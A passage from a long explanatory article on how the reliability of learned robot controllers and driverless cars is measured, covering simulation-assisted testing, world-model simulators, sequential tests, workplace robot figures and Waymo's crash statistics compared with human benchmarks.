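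Badithela and colleagues tested the method, which they call SureSim, on a real arm that picked up about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They paired 60 real evaluations with simulated ones and added hundreds or thousands of further simulations. For one controller, the correlation was about 0.7 and the method saved just over 25% of the real trials. For another, the correlation was about 0.6 and the saving just over 20%. The formula gives savings of about 50% and 35%. Part of the difference probably comes from SureSim's stronger guarantee, since its bounds hold for small samples and the formula is an approximation for large ones.

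To get these correlations, the researchers averaged simulated runs from 20 slightly different object positions around each real position, because a tiny shift can turn a success into a failure.

Two later papers extend the method. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) pairs real trials with scenes reconstructed in 3D. *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (Chen and Weng, 2026) combines simulators with bounds that stay valid no matter when the tester stops.

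Simulation has replaced a larger share of real samples in driving. *Sim2Val* (2025) paired road recordings with simulated reconstructions of the same scenes and found correlations above 0.9 between the two. For a measure of closest distance at intersections, 138 real samples combined with simulation were as informative as 807 real samples alone. But Badithela and colleagues found that this version of the method can produce bounds that hold less often than their stated confidence level. Closest distance can also be measured in every recorded encounter, but not every encounter includes a crash.

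### Why the correction does not reach rare failures

If the real robot never fails during the paired trials, the tester has no real failure to compare with the simulator. The most the tester can claim comes from this inequality:

real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + rate of trials that fail in reality but succeed in the simulator

Only real trials, each paired with a simulated run under the same conditions, can measure how often the real robot fails when the simulated one succeeds. If this never happens in 1,000 pairs, its rate could still be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence. The tester therefore can't claim a real failure rate below 0.3%, even after a billion simulated runs without a failure. Showing a rate of 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour would take 30 million failure-free hours of paired testing, the same as without a simulator.

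A few observed failures don't help much either. *Prediction-Powered Inference* calculates how accurate predictions must be before they reduce the number of real trials needed. If the outcome occurs half the time, the predictions must be wrong in fewer than 25% of cases, and if it occurs 10% of the time, in fewer than about 9.5%. By the same calculation, if a robot fails once in 1,000 trials, the simulator must mispredict fewer than about one trial in 1,000. A simulator that always predicted success would be wrong about that often, even though its predictions would contain no information about which trials fail.

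Badithela and colleagues encountered this problem at a performance level well below 99.9%. One controller averaged a score of 0.983 from three easy starting positions, with partial credit for incomplete tasks. The correlation between its real and simulated results was −0.05, and the differences between them had twice the variance of the real results. Adding simulations did not reduce the number of real trials needed.

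### How well do simulators predict real results?

Most published tests correlate controllers' success rates in the simulator with their success rates in reality, rather than comparing single trials. This correlation can be much higher than ρ, because the luck of individual trials averages out. A simulator could even predict every controller's average exactly without helping to predict which trials will fail. The correlation between success rates therefore can't replace ρ in the formula 1 − ρ².

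*RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) describes NVIDIA's physics simulator with 120 tabletop tasks. The simulator ranked four controllers in the same order as RoboArena, a shared programme of tests on real robots. A random guess would match that order once in 24 attempts on average. The correlation between success rates in the two was only 0.68, and the best controller succeeded in 28% of simulated trials. *MolmoSpaces* (2026), which also uses physics simulation, reports a higher correlation of 0.96 for picking, with wider error bars for opening and closing things.

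Other researchers test controllers in learned world models, which generate the camera images that the controller responds to. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind adapted its video generator Veo for this purpose and compared its predictions with more than 1,600 real trials. The model ranked eight versions of a controller accurately, but the success rates it predicted were lower than the real ones. For one controller facing new backgrounds, distracting toys and unfamiliar objects, the correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86. The simulated episodes lasted only eight seconds, and objects sometimes appeared in them out of nowhere.

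Several world models did better. *RoboWorld* (2026) reproduced the RoboArena comparison of eight controllers in 100 hours on a data-centre graphics processor. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a similar correlation for six controllers, but its model received actions recorded on the real robots, so the controllers never had to react to generated images. In *PlayWorld* (2026) and *ProWorld* (2026), the controllers did react to generated images.

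| Test | What it compared | Correlation with real success rates |
|---|---|---|
| RoboLab, Yang and colleagues | 4 controllers | 0.68 |
| Google DeepMind's Veo model | 1 controller in changed scenes | 0.86 |
| *PlayWorld* | Controllers of varied design | 0.88 |
| *ProWorld* | 12 pairs of a controller and a task | 0.95 |
| *MolmoSpaces* | Controllers on picking tasks | 0.96 |
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | 6 controllers, recorded actions | 0.983 |
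| *RoboWorld* | 8 controllers | 0.989 |

These figures come from the simulators' own developers, and rival models often do worse in the same tests. In ProWorld's comparison, two other world models reached 0.33 and 0.67. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven world models with a conventional simulator that stood in for reality. The best world model reached 0.597, while running the conventional simulator a second time gave 0.942.

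The direction of the bias also varies. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MiraBench*, found that world models often show success after actions that should fail, perhaps because their training recordings contain few failures. *DreamTrue* (2026) describes models that show a completed task after a failed grasp, and both models in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made tasks easier than they were on the real robot. Google DeepMind's model, however, underestimated success. A developer therefore can't lower every simulated success rate by a standard amount and has to measure each simulator's bias.

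World models are especially inaccurate where a small change makes a controller fail. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, turning a bottle another 20 degrees cut a controller's success rate from 100% to 0%. Four of the seven models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of 20 percentage points. Across all the tests of this kind, 95.2% of the predictions understated the change. An engineer who used such a model to set the limits of an operating domain would set them too wide.

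*GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 324,000 segments of simulated robot runs and found that small errors grow over long tasks, as each generated segment becomes the starting point for the next. Some common measures of video quality also give good scores to a model that ignores the robot's actions and generates a still picture.

### Near 100% success

High correlations across good and bad controllers don't show that a simulator can tell a very good one from an excellent one. ProWorld's results fit the line

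simulated success = 0.82 × real success + 10.5 percentage points

If the line held near 100% real success, a controller with 99% real success would score 91.7% in the model, and one with 99.9% would score 92.4%. Most of the simulated failures would come from errors in the model.

World models are more useful for finding failures than for estimating how often they happen, because one careful real trial can confirm a simulated failure, while checking a simulated success rate takes many. Google DeepMind's team used edited scenes in a world model to look for unsafe behaviour. In one scene, a controller told to quickly grab a red block touched a person's hand. In another, it closed a laptop while scissors were lying on the keyboard. The team then reproduced both mistakes on a real robot, using props.

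### Faults in the scoring

A simulated benchmark can give misleading scores even when its physics is accurate. *Closed-Loop Physics-Based Manipulation Evaluation at a Commodity Price* (Kshirsagar and Rypkema, 2026) reports results from a simulated Toyota Research Institute task in which an arm must put a box inside a circle. In five of the 200 scenes, the box started directly above the circle, and the software recorded a success after about 0.3 seconds, before the robot had meaningfully acted. A controller that did nothing would have scored 2.5%. Removing those scenes lowered one trained controller's score from 7.5% to 5.1%.

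That fault matters most for weak controllers. If a controller failed in 1% of the valid scenes, the five free successes would lower its apparent failure rate only to 0.975%. Scoring mistakes are more serious when failures are rare. If the software wrongly marked 1% of successes as failures, a robot that fails once in 1,000 trials would appear to fail about 11 times.

Scoring mistakes in the robot's favour hide failures. *NVIDIA shares how to evaluate general-purpose robot policies for real-world deployment* (Yang, 2026) describes a robot that was told to put all the plastic bottles in a bin and also put in an orange, which the software counted as a success. Yang also warns that controllers are often trained and tested in nearly identical simulated scenes, so a high score may only show that they have memorised the setup.

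A person or a model must also judge whether the robot succeeded in a world model's video. In WorldFailBench, two AI models gave the same verdict on 90.1% of the videos, and in a sample of those shared verdicts, 97% matched human judgment. An expert judged the videos on which the models disagreed. Judging this accurate can distinguish a 40% success rate from an 80% one, but not 99% from 99.9%.

### Replaying recorded road events

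Self-driving car companies can rebuild a recorded event in a simulator and change one thing about it, which is called counterfactual replay. For example, they may install new software in the car, remove a safety driver's intervention, or have a pedestrian step out later.

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second when a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead. The car reacts after half a second, brakes at 6 metres per second squared and stops about 4 metres short. If the pedestrian steps out half a second later, the car is 7.5 metres closer and hits them at 6.7 metres per second. If a wet road limits braking to 4 metres per second squared, the car hits them at the same speed even with the original timing. If the pedestrian sees the car and jumps back, there may be no collision in any of these cases.

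The replay's result therefore depends on the simulated brakes and pedestrian. Estimating a crash rate from it also requires a mix of situations that matches how often each one really occurs. If pedestrians were equally likely to step out at any moment within half a second of the recorded one, a quarter of these encounters would end in a collision on the dry road. One recording isn't enough to tell whether their timing is actually spread that way.

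In the simplest kind of replay, all other road users follow their recorded paths. If the new software brakes earlier than the old software did, the car behind may hit the simulated car, although a real driver would have slowed down. Replay can also miss collisions, because a driver who made way for the original car will do the same in the replay whatever the new software does. Simulated drivers who react avoid both problems, but engineers then have to check that they react as people do.

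Before simulating a changed version of a recorded event, engineers can replay the event unchanged and compare the result with the recording. If the two differ, the simulator is wrong. Even if they match, the simulator could still be wrong about the changed version, because there is no recording of that version to check it against.

### What a safety argument can use

Replay results can enter a safety case as one part of a calculation:

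crashes per mile = sum over kinds of encounter (encounters per mile × chance of a crash in each) + crashes in situations nobody simulated

The crash rate for a known type of encounter can be estimated by multiplying its frequency in road records by the chance of a crash in simulation. If pedestrians step out in front of the fleet once every 10,000 miles and the car hits 0.1% of them in simulation, the estimate is one such crash per 10 million miles. If track tests with dummies show that the simulator could understate the risk by a factor of three, the safety case should assume one per 3.3 million miles. The risk from situations the fleet hasn't met before needs separate evidence, such as a Good–Turing estimate of how often they occur.

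Simulation is more reliable when developers compare two versions of the software on the same events, because a bias that affects both versions equally largely cancels out. Such a comparison can support the claim that an update did not make the car more dangerous. A developer needs that evidence in order to keep relying on miles driven with the old version. If the developer tuned the new version on those same events, the bias no longer cancels, because the new version may have learned the simulator's errors. The developer therefore has to keep some recorded events out of training and use them only for the comparison.

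## How reliable have learned manipulation robots been shown to be?

The best-documented learned robots fail about once in a hundred attempts at simple, repeated jobs such as folding boxes. Warehouse picking robots may fail as rarely as once in a thousand attempts, while household robots in unfamiliar homes fail almost half the time. Most of these figures come from the companies that make the robots.

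Laboratories usually give each controller only 10 to 60 trials on real hardware, according to *Beyond Binary Success*. Even 20 successes in 20 trials are consistent with a true failure rate of up to 14%, and distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes hundreds of trials. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* reviews 113 papers on robot hands, of which only 70 report how many trials their success rates are based on. Ninety-eight define success, but no two use the same definition, so success rates from different papers are seldom comparable. In one paper, a grasp succeeds if the hand holds the object 10 centimetres above the table for 20 seconds, and in another if it holds the object for half a second in simulation.

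### Comparing controllers with fewer trials

A sequential test saves trials by letting the evaluator check the results after every trial and stop once they are conclusive. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder et al., 2025) introduced STEP, a sequential test that compares two controllers by their successes and failures. *Beyond Binary Success* extends sequential testing to graded scores, which give partial credit for an unfinished task.

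The graded method works like a series of bets on the new controller. The evaluator starts with an evidence score of 1, runs both controllers once, and updates the score:

new evidence = old evidence × (1 + ξ × (new controller's result − old controller's result))

Both results and the stake ξ lie between 0 and 1, and the evaluator sets ξ before each pair of trials. With ξ = 0.5, the evidence grows by half when only the new controller succeeds and falls by half when only the old one does. At 95% confidence, the evaluator declares the new controller better once the evidence reaches 20, which takes eight wins in a row at this stake. If the new controller is no better, the evidence doesn't grow on average, so it has at most a one in 20 chance of reaching 20, however long the test runs.

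Graded scores help because both controllers fail in many pairs of trials. If the new controller completes six of eight steps and the old one completes three, the pair adds no evidence to a test that counts only successes. With partial credit, it raises the evidence by 19%.

*Beyond Binary Success* applied both tests to results from five long jobs on real robots at the Toyota Research Institute, with at most 50 trials per controller on each job.

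| Job | Trials per controller, success or failure only | Trials per controller, graded scores |
|---|---|---|
| Setting a breakfast table | 15 | 12 |
| Clearing a counter | 23 | 16 |
| Coring and slicing an apple | no decision after 50 | 29 |
| Cleaning up litter | no decision after 50 | 36 |
| Installing a bicycle brake rotor | no decision after 50 | no decision after 50 |

The full comparison would have taken 500 trials. STEP needed 376, and the graded test needed 286. In a similar comparison in simulation, STEP reduced the total from 2,000 to 1,280, and the graded test reduced it to 598.

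However, a buyer wants to know how often a robot finishes the whole job, and a graded test measures how much of the job it completes on average. Suppose one controller always completes seven of eight steps, and another finishes the whole job 80% of the time and otherwise completes no steps. The first has the higher average score, 0.875 against 0.8, but it never finishes the job.

Sequential tests also help much less with certifying a single controller. A robot can't pass at 95% confidence with fewer trials than the failure-free test requires, so early stopping mainly saves time on robots that will fail. Comparisons also need many more trials when both robots are good. If one succeeds 99% of the time and the other 99.9%, both succeed in almost every pair of trials, and those pairs add no evidence. Even with the best possible stake, the betting test would take about 700 pairs on average to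 tell these robots apart, and about 7,000 to tell 99.9% from 99.99%. Partial credit hardly helps at that level, because both robots complete every step in nearly every trial.

### A careful comparison at Toyota

The trials on those five jobs come from *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, in which Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues (2025) tested whether pretraining on many tasks makes a controller better at one of them. They pretrained a network on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, trained it further on single tasks, and compared the results with controllers that had learned each task from scratch. The comparison used 1,800 real trials and more than 47,000 simulated ones.

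For each starting position, an evaluator ran all the controllers in random order without knowing which one was running. The evaluator used a camera image with the desired scene laid over it to put every object back in the same place. Random order matters because laboratory conditions drift. In one example from Google Research's *The Importance of A/B Testing in Robotics*, success rates were measured in different weeks, and all but one differed from a baseline by more than chance should allow, although nobody had changed anything. A team that tested its old controller one week and its new one the next could easily have mistaken this drift for progress.

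Barreiros and colleagues also had other staff rescore about a quarter of the real trials. The second scorers disagreed with the original verdict on success in 2.3% of those trials. Scoring with this level of disagreement is accurate enough to compare controllers that succeed about half the time, but not ones that rarely fail.

On average across the tasks, the pretrained controllers did better than those trained from scratch. The pretrained controller sometimes set the whole breakfast table, which the controller trained from scratch never did. With only 15% of the demonstrations for that task, the pretrained controller completed more of the steps than the controller trained from scratch did with all of them. The evidence was weaker for the five long tasks taken individually, where pretraining clearly raised the success rate on two and the share of steps completed on four.

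The study provides little evidence of how reliable a robot could become, because the researchers deliberately made the tasks hard. They aimed for success rates of around 50% so that differences between controllers would show. As Barreiros and colleagues point out, 50 trials leave a confidence interval 20 to 30 percentage points wide, so the real-robot tests could detect only large effects. The intervals also apply only to the particular networks tested. Training again on the same data could produce a better or worse controller, and the researchers didn't measure this variation because it would have been too expensive.

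*Data from: A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models* (2026) provides the result of every trial behind the main comparisons in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models*, so other researchers can recalculate the statistics, as *Beyond Binary Success* did with its sequential tests.

### What GEN-1's long runs show

Generalist pretrained GEN-1 on half a million hours of recordings, and the model then reached much higher success rates with about one hour of robot data per task.

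| Task | GEN-0's design without pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

In the five months between the two models, the average failure rate fell from 36% to 1%, an improvement of about one and a half nines. Generalist says that GEN-1 doesn't reach 99% success on every task the company tried, and that some jobs would need a higher rate before the robot was useful. The announcement doesn't include trial counts, so readers can't calculate margins of error for these percentages.

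The company reports the lengths of several runs in which nobody had to intervene. If we treat each run as a test without failures, we can use its length to calculate an upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence. Runs chosen for display are weaker evidence than runs whose length and number the company fixed in advance, so the last column of the next table shows what the limit would be if the company had made ten attempts and shown only the best one.

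| Task | Unbroken run | Highest failure rate, single planned run | Highest failure rate, best of ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packing blocks | 1,800 | 0.17% | 0.29% |
| Folding boxes | 200 | 1.5% | 2.6% |
| Servicing vacuum cleaners | 200 | 1.5% | 2.6% |
| Packing phones | 100 | 3.0% | 5.1% |
| Folding T-shirts | 86 | 3.4% | 5.9% |

The block-packing run is strong evidence of a failure rate below 1%, even if it was the best of ten runs, because a robot that failed 1% of the time would have almost no chance of packing 1,800 blocks in a row. The box-folding run could much more easily be a lucky run picked from several. A robot with the same failure rate has a 13% chance of folding 200 boxes in a row and a 76% chance of doing so at least once in ten attempts.

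The run of 200 boxes also covers only about 40 minutes of folding, since GEN-1 folds a box in about 12 seconds. A robot that averages four failures per hour of folding could still produce that record. Long runs on one table also repeat the same lighting, camera positions and type of object, so they are little evidence of how the robot would do elsewhere.

### Robots at work

Workplace results cover far more attempts than laboratory tests do. The next table combines company figures from three sources: *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for the research organisation Epoch AI; City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In*; and Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*.

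| Robot and job | Amount of work | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| DYNA Robotics, folding napkins | over 850 in 24 hours | 99.4% success, no interventions |
| DYNA Robotics, folding towels for businesses | over 200,000 in three months | 99% accepted for quality |
| CATL, plugging connectors into battery packs | not stated | 99% success |
| Leju Robotics, loading bearing parts | over 60,000 in about 1,000 hours | above 98% success |
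| Figure, sorting packages | one hour | about 95% success |
| Figure, household tasks | 30 unfamiliar homes | 56% success |

The table's top results come from narrow jobs with fairly uniform objects. DYNA's robots fold towels and napkins for commercial customers, and CATL's robots plug the same kinds of connectors into battery packs. CATL's result is impressive because the connectors hang from flexible cables, which twist and sag.

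Warehouses have the most mature robots. Rivière and Denain estimate that these robots succeed at picking and unloading over 99% of the time, and possibly 99.9%. The figures come from interviews with roboticists, which are weaker evidence than a published count, but the robots have stayed in commercial use. Amazon's Vulcan picks and stows items as different as books and bags of sweets, and calls for help when it can't handle one. Rivière and Denain note that purpose-built systems already work well on such jobs, so the figures are less informative about the general-purpose learned controllers that companies now hope to use in homes and on assembly lines.

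Of the 11 handling and assembly tasks in the review, Rivière and Denain classify only this kind of picking as commercially deployed. They consider package sorting, laundry folding and bedroom tidying proven in the laboratory. The other seven, including cooking and furniture assembly, are further behind.

About a dozen of Leju's Kuavo humanoids load parts at the bearing factory. At 60 parts an hour, a 98% success rate means one failure for every 50 minutes a robot works. Reaching that rate took about 15,000 practice grasps, because when the robots arrived, their hands couldn't hold the parts steadily. Each loading cycle still takes 35 to 40 seconds, compared with about 15 for a skilled worker. The robots may still be worthwhile for a factory that often changes its products, since a fixed arm would need adapting after each change.

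At BMW's plant in South Carolina, Figure's humanoid robot placed more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts for welding in about 1,250 hours. The Czech news site Centrum.cz calculates a rate of just under 72 parts an hour and concludes that the figures mainly demonstrate endurance (*Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi*). Calculating a failure rate would also require a count of the parts that the robot dropped, misplaced or left for a person to load.

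The BMW robot also did a single operation throughout the pilot. Its successor, Figure 03, arrived at the plant in June 2026 to do a harder job, taking unsorted parts out of large containers and arranging them on carts in the right order. The Russian newspaper Ведомости described the new job in *Андроиды выходят на смену* (December 2026) and reported that most humanoids in factories were still test projects.

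### New objects, lighting and homes

Figure's results in homes show how much reliability depends on the surroundings. Figure trained its robots to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds, then tested them in 30 homes that were not used in training. The robots completed the whole task in 56% of trials. Without pretraining on Figure's recordings of human behaviour, they did so in 9%.

Pretraining cut the failure rate from 91% to 44%, about a third of a nine. The 56% success rate is also an uncertain estimate for homes in general. Trials in the same home share its furniture, floor and lighting, so in the worst case the study has only 30 independent results, and the margin of error would be about 18 percentage points either way.

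Success rates fall with less familiar objects, even within the same task. According to Rivière and Denain, Physical Intelligence reports 95% success at folding T-shirts and shorts but 75% on harder items such as jeans. The company's robots have also folded 50 new items in a new home, which is better evidence of transfer than most developers offer, since most demonstrations show a robot in the place where it was trained. Rivière and Denain advise readers to assume that a skill doesn't transfer unless somebody has shown that it does.

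In the Toyota study, Barreiros and colleagues changed the lighting, camera positions, colours and textures in simulation, and success fell on most tasks. Pretraining helped more under these changed conditions. The pretrained controllers clearly beat those trained from scratch on ten of 16 familiar tasks, compared with three under normal conditions.

Under normal conditions, the pretrained controller for turning a cup upside down never moved the robot from its starting position in 89 of 200 trials, but this freezing disappeared when the researchers changed the scene. A developer therefore can't safely assume that a robot will always do best in the conditions closest to its training data, or that its failure rate will vary smoothly as conditions change.

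On real robots, the researchers tested at least five new versions of each important object. That is more than many studies use, but still a small sample. Even if a robot handled all five versions of a mug, for example, it could fail on up to 45% of other mugs, at 95% confidence.

In the bearing factory, oil on the floor, people walking past and changes in light required repeated additions to the training data. City News Service reports that a success rate above 95% was feasible in the laboratory, but that keeping it above 98% on the production line required data collected there.

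A robot can also learn a skill long before it performs it reliably. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the creator of a set of household challenges known as the Robot Olympics says he had thought that two of them, using a key and spreading peanut butter, would require a sense of force. Physical Intelligence's robots did both using only cameras and many demonstrations, and he said he had "wildly underestimated" what was possible. Yet the average success rate on the company's Olympic tasks was around 52%, according to Rivière and Denain. A single success shows that a robot can turn a key, but not how often it fails, which someone who relies on it to open the front door needs to know. Agia draws the same distinction between capability and reliability.

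### Counting interventions

For most owners, a count of how often people had to help a robot is more useful than a video of it working. If the count includes help from remote operators, it shows labour costs that a success rate can leave out. Loki Robotics says its cleaning robots have worked eight-hour shifts for more than six months, but people had to steer them remotely in many unusual situations. 1X plans to sell its home robot NEO with basic autonomy and let owners schedule remote supervision by an expert for harder tasks.

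However, a robot can fail at a task without anyone intervening. In DYNA's 24-hour run, the robot folded 850 napkins with a 99.4% success rate and no interventions, which means about five were folded badly. For a laundry, five bad napkins a day may cost less than one jam that stops the machine. A 24-hour run without interventions is still compatible with an average of one every eight hours, if interventions occur independently, so a laundry that wanted to leave the robot alone overnight would need a longer record.

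The number of interventions also depends on the people supervising the robot, as it does with safety drivers in self-driving cars. *Physical AI* warns that although fewer interventions may reduce cost, withholding help when the robot needs it can make the work less safe or leave it unfinished. A useful record would therefore state when operators were supposed to intervene and how many tasks became unsafe or went unfinished without their help.

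Selective reporting can distort even independent comparisons. In RoboArena, volunteers run pairs of controllers on their own robots and report which one did better. The blog post *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* describes teams that often failed to complete all their assigned evaluations. If a team left out a third of the comparisons that its own controller lost, a controller only as good as its rivals would appear to win 60% of the time. Fixing the list of trials and publishing every result would prevent this.

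### Hardly anyone counts dangerous failures

Nearly all these figures concern task failures, even where the task involves some danger. For example, the Toyota robots used a knife to slice apples, but the study's two main measures, success and the share of steps completed, don't distinguish dropping the knife from dropping an apple.

The operating hours are also far too few to support a claim about injuries. Even if BMW's robot had endangered nobody in 1,250 hours, its rate of dangerous failures could be as high as 2,400 per million hours at 95% confidence. The usual limit for an industrial robot's protective stop is less than one per million hours. BMW also installed extra barriers and partitions for the pilot, and Vulcan works in a zone without people. An injury-free record would reflect these precautions as well as the controller, so it would not carry over to a robot working in an open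 aisle.

More capable robots may also cause harm in new ways. Generalist describes GEN-1 shaking a bag to settle an object inside it and reaching for things as they fall, though nobody had specifically trained it to do either. Such improvisation helps the robot recover from mistakes and may be one reason its success rates are high, but Generalist acknowledges that it can also be a liability. For example, a robot that lunges after a falling box could hit a worker reaching for the same box.

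## How reliable have driverless cars been shown to be?

Driverless taxis have operated among the public long enough for researchers to count the people they injure, which nobody can yet do for learned robot arms. By the end of June 2026, taxis run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. They had about three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, or 0.01 per million miles. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance, or 0.21 per million miles. The taxis had about 183 crashes with any reported injury, 82% fewer than the estimated 1,024 for human drivers.

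With only three crashes, the 95% confidence interval for the long-run average is wide, from 0.6 to 8.8 crashes over that distance. If the human benchmark is right, the true reduction in serious crashes could therefore be anywhere from 85% to 99%.

| City | Driverless miles | Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo | Injury crashes per million miles, human benchmark | Serious crashes, Waymo | Serious crashes expected of human drivers |
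|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 | 1.95 | 1 | 10 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 million | 0.67 | 6.71 | 2 | 33 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 | 2.49 | 0 | 10 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 | 3.25 | 0 | 4 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 | 6.44 | 0 | 2 |

The zero for Atlanta is weak evidence, because a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a 15% chance of the same result. The zero for Los Angeles is much stronger evidence. Waymo's injury rate varies much less between cities than the human benchmark does. Waymo had 90% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark in San Francisco but only 65% fewer in Los Angeles, and the gap comes mainly from the difference between the two benchmarks. These percentages therefore depend on how Waymo calculated the benchmarks.

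### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo's cars have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 in the benchmark Waymo uses for human drivers. That benchmark is five times the national figure of about 0.75 people injured per million miles on US roads. The national figure is close to Waymo's rate, but it doesn't show that the cars are hardly safer than human drivers, because it counts injured people rather than crashes.

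Part of the difference comes from counting vehicles instead of crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one in 100. Waymo knows only its own cars' miles, so it needs the rate per driver. The average US crash involves about 1.8 vehicles.

Waymo also corrects for crashes that drivers never report to the police. NHTSA estimates that these make up 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo divides the police figure by 0.68. These two steps multiply the national rate by about 2.6. Most of the remaining difference comes from location. The benchmark uses police records from the counties where Waymo operates, covers only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. It also gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, which tend to be dense areas with more crashes.

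The correction for unreported crashes is the least certain step, since a national estimate may not fit every city. Without it, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries or for crashes in which an airbag inflates, and it still had 82% fewer airbag crashes than human drivers. Waymo's taxis often drive empty, which could lower their count of injury crashes but not of airbag crashes, because airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car.

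Waymo can't adjust for the time of day because the mileage data for human drivers are annual averages. It counts a serious injury only if a police report confirms it, and it marks a case as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. If two of the unknown cases were serious injuries, the reduction would fall from 95% to 91%.

Leaving drunk drivers out of the human average would make little difference. Drunk driving accounts for roughly three in ten road deaths, and if we removed that share of the expected serious crashes, Waymo would still have had 93% fewer than expected. Waymo's newer cars don't explain the result either. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared Waymo's claims over 25 million miles with claims for human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo had 86% fewer claims for property damage and 90% fewer for injuries.

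### The insurance institute's study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US car insurers, made its own comparison in July 2026. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) used crash reports that Waymo and its competitors filed with the government from 2021 to 2024. The comparison was difficult mainly because driverless car companies had to report trivial incidents, such as a car scraping its underside while entering a car park, while human drivers report only about half of all crashes.

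The researchers first removed duplicates, incidents off public roads and events that were not crashes. They then read the descriptions of the remaining 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They always counted a crash in which an airbag inflated, but not one in which somebody complained of pain but left the scene. They judged 22% of the crashes reportable, and 64 of those involved a Waymo with nobody at the wheel.

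Waymo's cars had driven about 50 million miles without a driver, and their crash rate was 68% below that of human drivers in the same areas and years. With 64 crashes, the margin of error puts the reduction between about 59% and 75%. Injury crashes were 81% less common, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Waymo's own figure is 82%, based on a different method and a later period. Because the two figures agree, Waymo's choice of benchmark is unlikely to explain the result. The study still relied on Waymo for the mileage and crash descriptions.

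Results varied more by city. Waymo had 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles and 35% fewer in San Francisco. In Austin it had 4% more, but the sample was small. Waymo reports a much larger reduction in San Francisco, 90%, but counts only injury crashes. The institute's figure includes crashes without injuries, which may explain the gap. If San Francisco's police write reports on few of these, human drivers would look safer than they are. This explanation is a guess and can't be checked from the study's summary.

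The institute was more critical of the federal data than of Waymo. Companies must report crashes but not miles driven, and nobody can calculate a crash rate without the miles. The institute's president, David Harkey, said the reporting system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". Teoh and colleagues also think that reading every crash description by hand is unsustainable as fleets grow. Their study covers less than a fifth of the miles Waymo had driven by June 2026.

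Changes in reporting rules can also look like changes in safety. Waymo reported about 57 crashes per million miles in 2023 and fewer than six in 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times article *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026). In 2025 the government stopped requiring reports of the most trivial incidents, so some of that drop probably comes from the new rules.

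### Who hit whom

Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviews Waymo's accounts of 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. In 12 more, somebody hit a stopped Waymo from another direction, and in another 12, somebody ran into a moving one. Two crashes involved no contact with the Waymo, and in four the fault was mixed or unclear.

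One of those four was the crash in Santa Monica in January 2026, when a child ran out from between cars near a school. The Waymo braked from 17 to 6 miles per hour before it hit her, and she had minor injuries. Waymo argues that a human driver would have hit her harder. But a careful driver might have been going more slowly during the morning drop-off, 40 feet from a 15-mile-per-hour zone.

Waymo's clearest mistakes involved stopping in the wrong place. In October 2025, a routing error sent a car that was not approved for freeways onto US 101, where it stopped in the right-hand lane just past the entrance ramp. Two minutes later, an SUV swerved around it and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Waymo leaves this crash out of its comparison with human drivers because nothing touched the Waymo car. The rule has a fair reason, since police records also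 omit cars that were not hit, but it excludes one of the crashes for which Waymo bears the most responsibility.

Stopping isn't always the safe choice after a crash either. In November 2025 a Waymo in Arizona ran over the foot of a teenager who had climbed out while it was moving, then stayed on his foot for more than eight minutes. Moving can also be the wrong response. In 2023 a car from Waymo's former rival Cruise stopped on top of a woman in San Francisco whom another driver had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over to the kerb.

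### The death rate is still open

Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result. At the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about three deaths over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. RAND's failure-free test, which requires a similar distance of 275 million miles, doesn't apply because people have died in crashes involving Waymo's cars.

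There have been three fatal crashes, and the Waymo was empty in each.

| Place and date | What happened |
|---|---|
| San Francisco, January 2025 | A driver hit a line of standing traffic that included the Waymo |
| Arizona, 2025 | A motorcyclist hit the Waymo from behind as it slowed to turn into a car park |
| Dallas, August 2026 | A car hit a pedestrian and threw him into the side of the Waymo |

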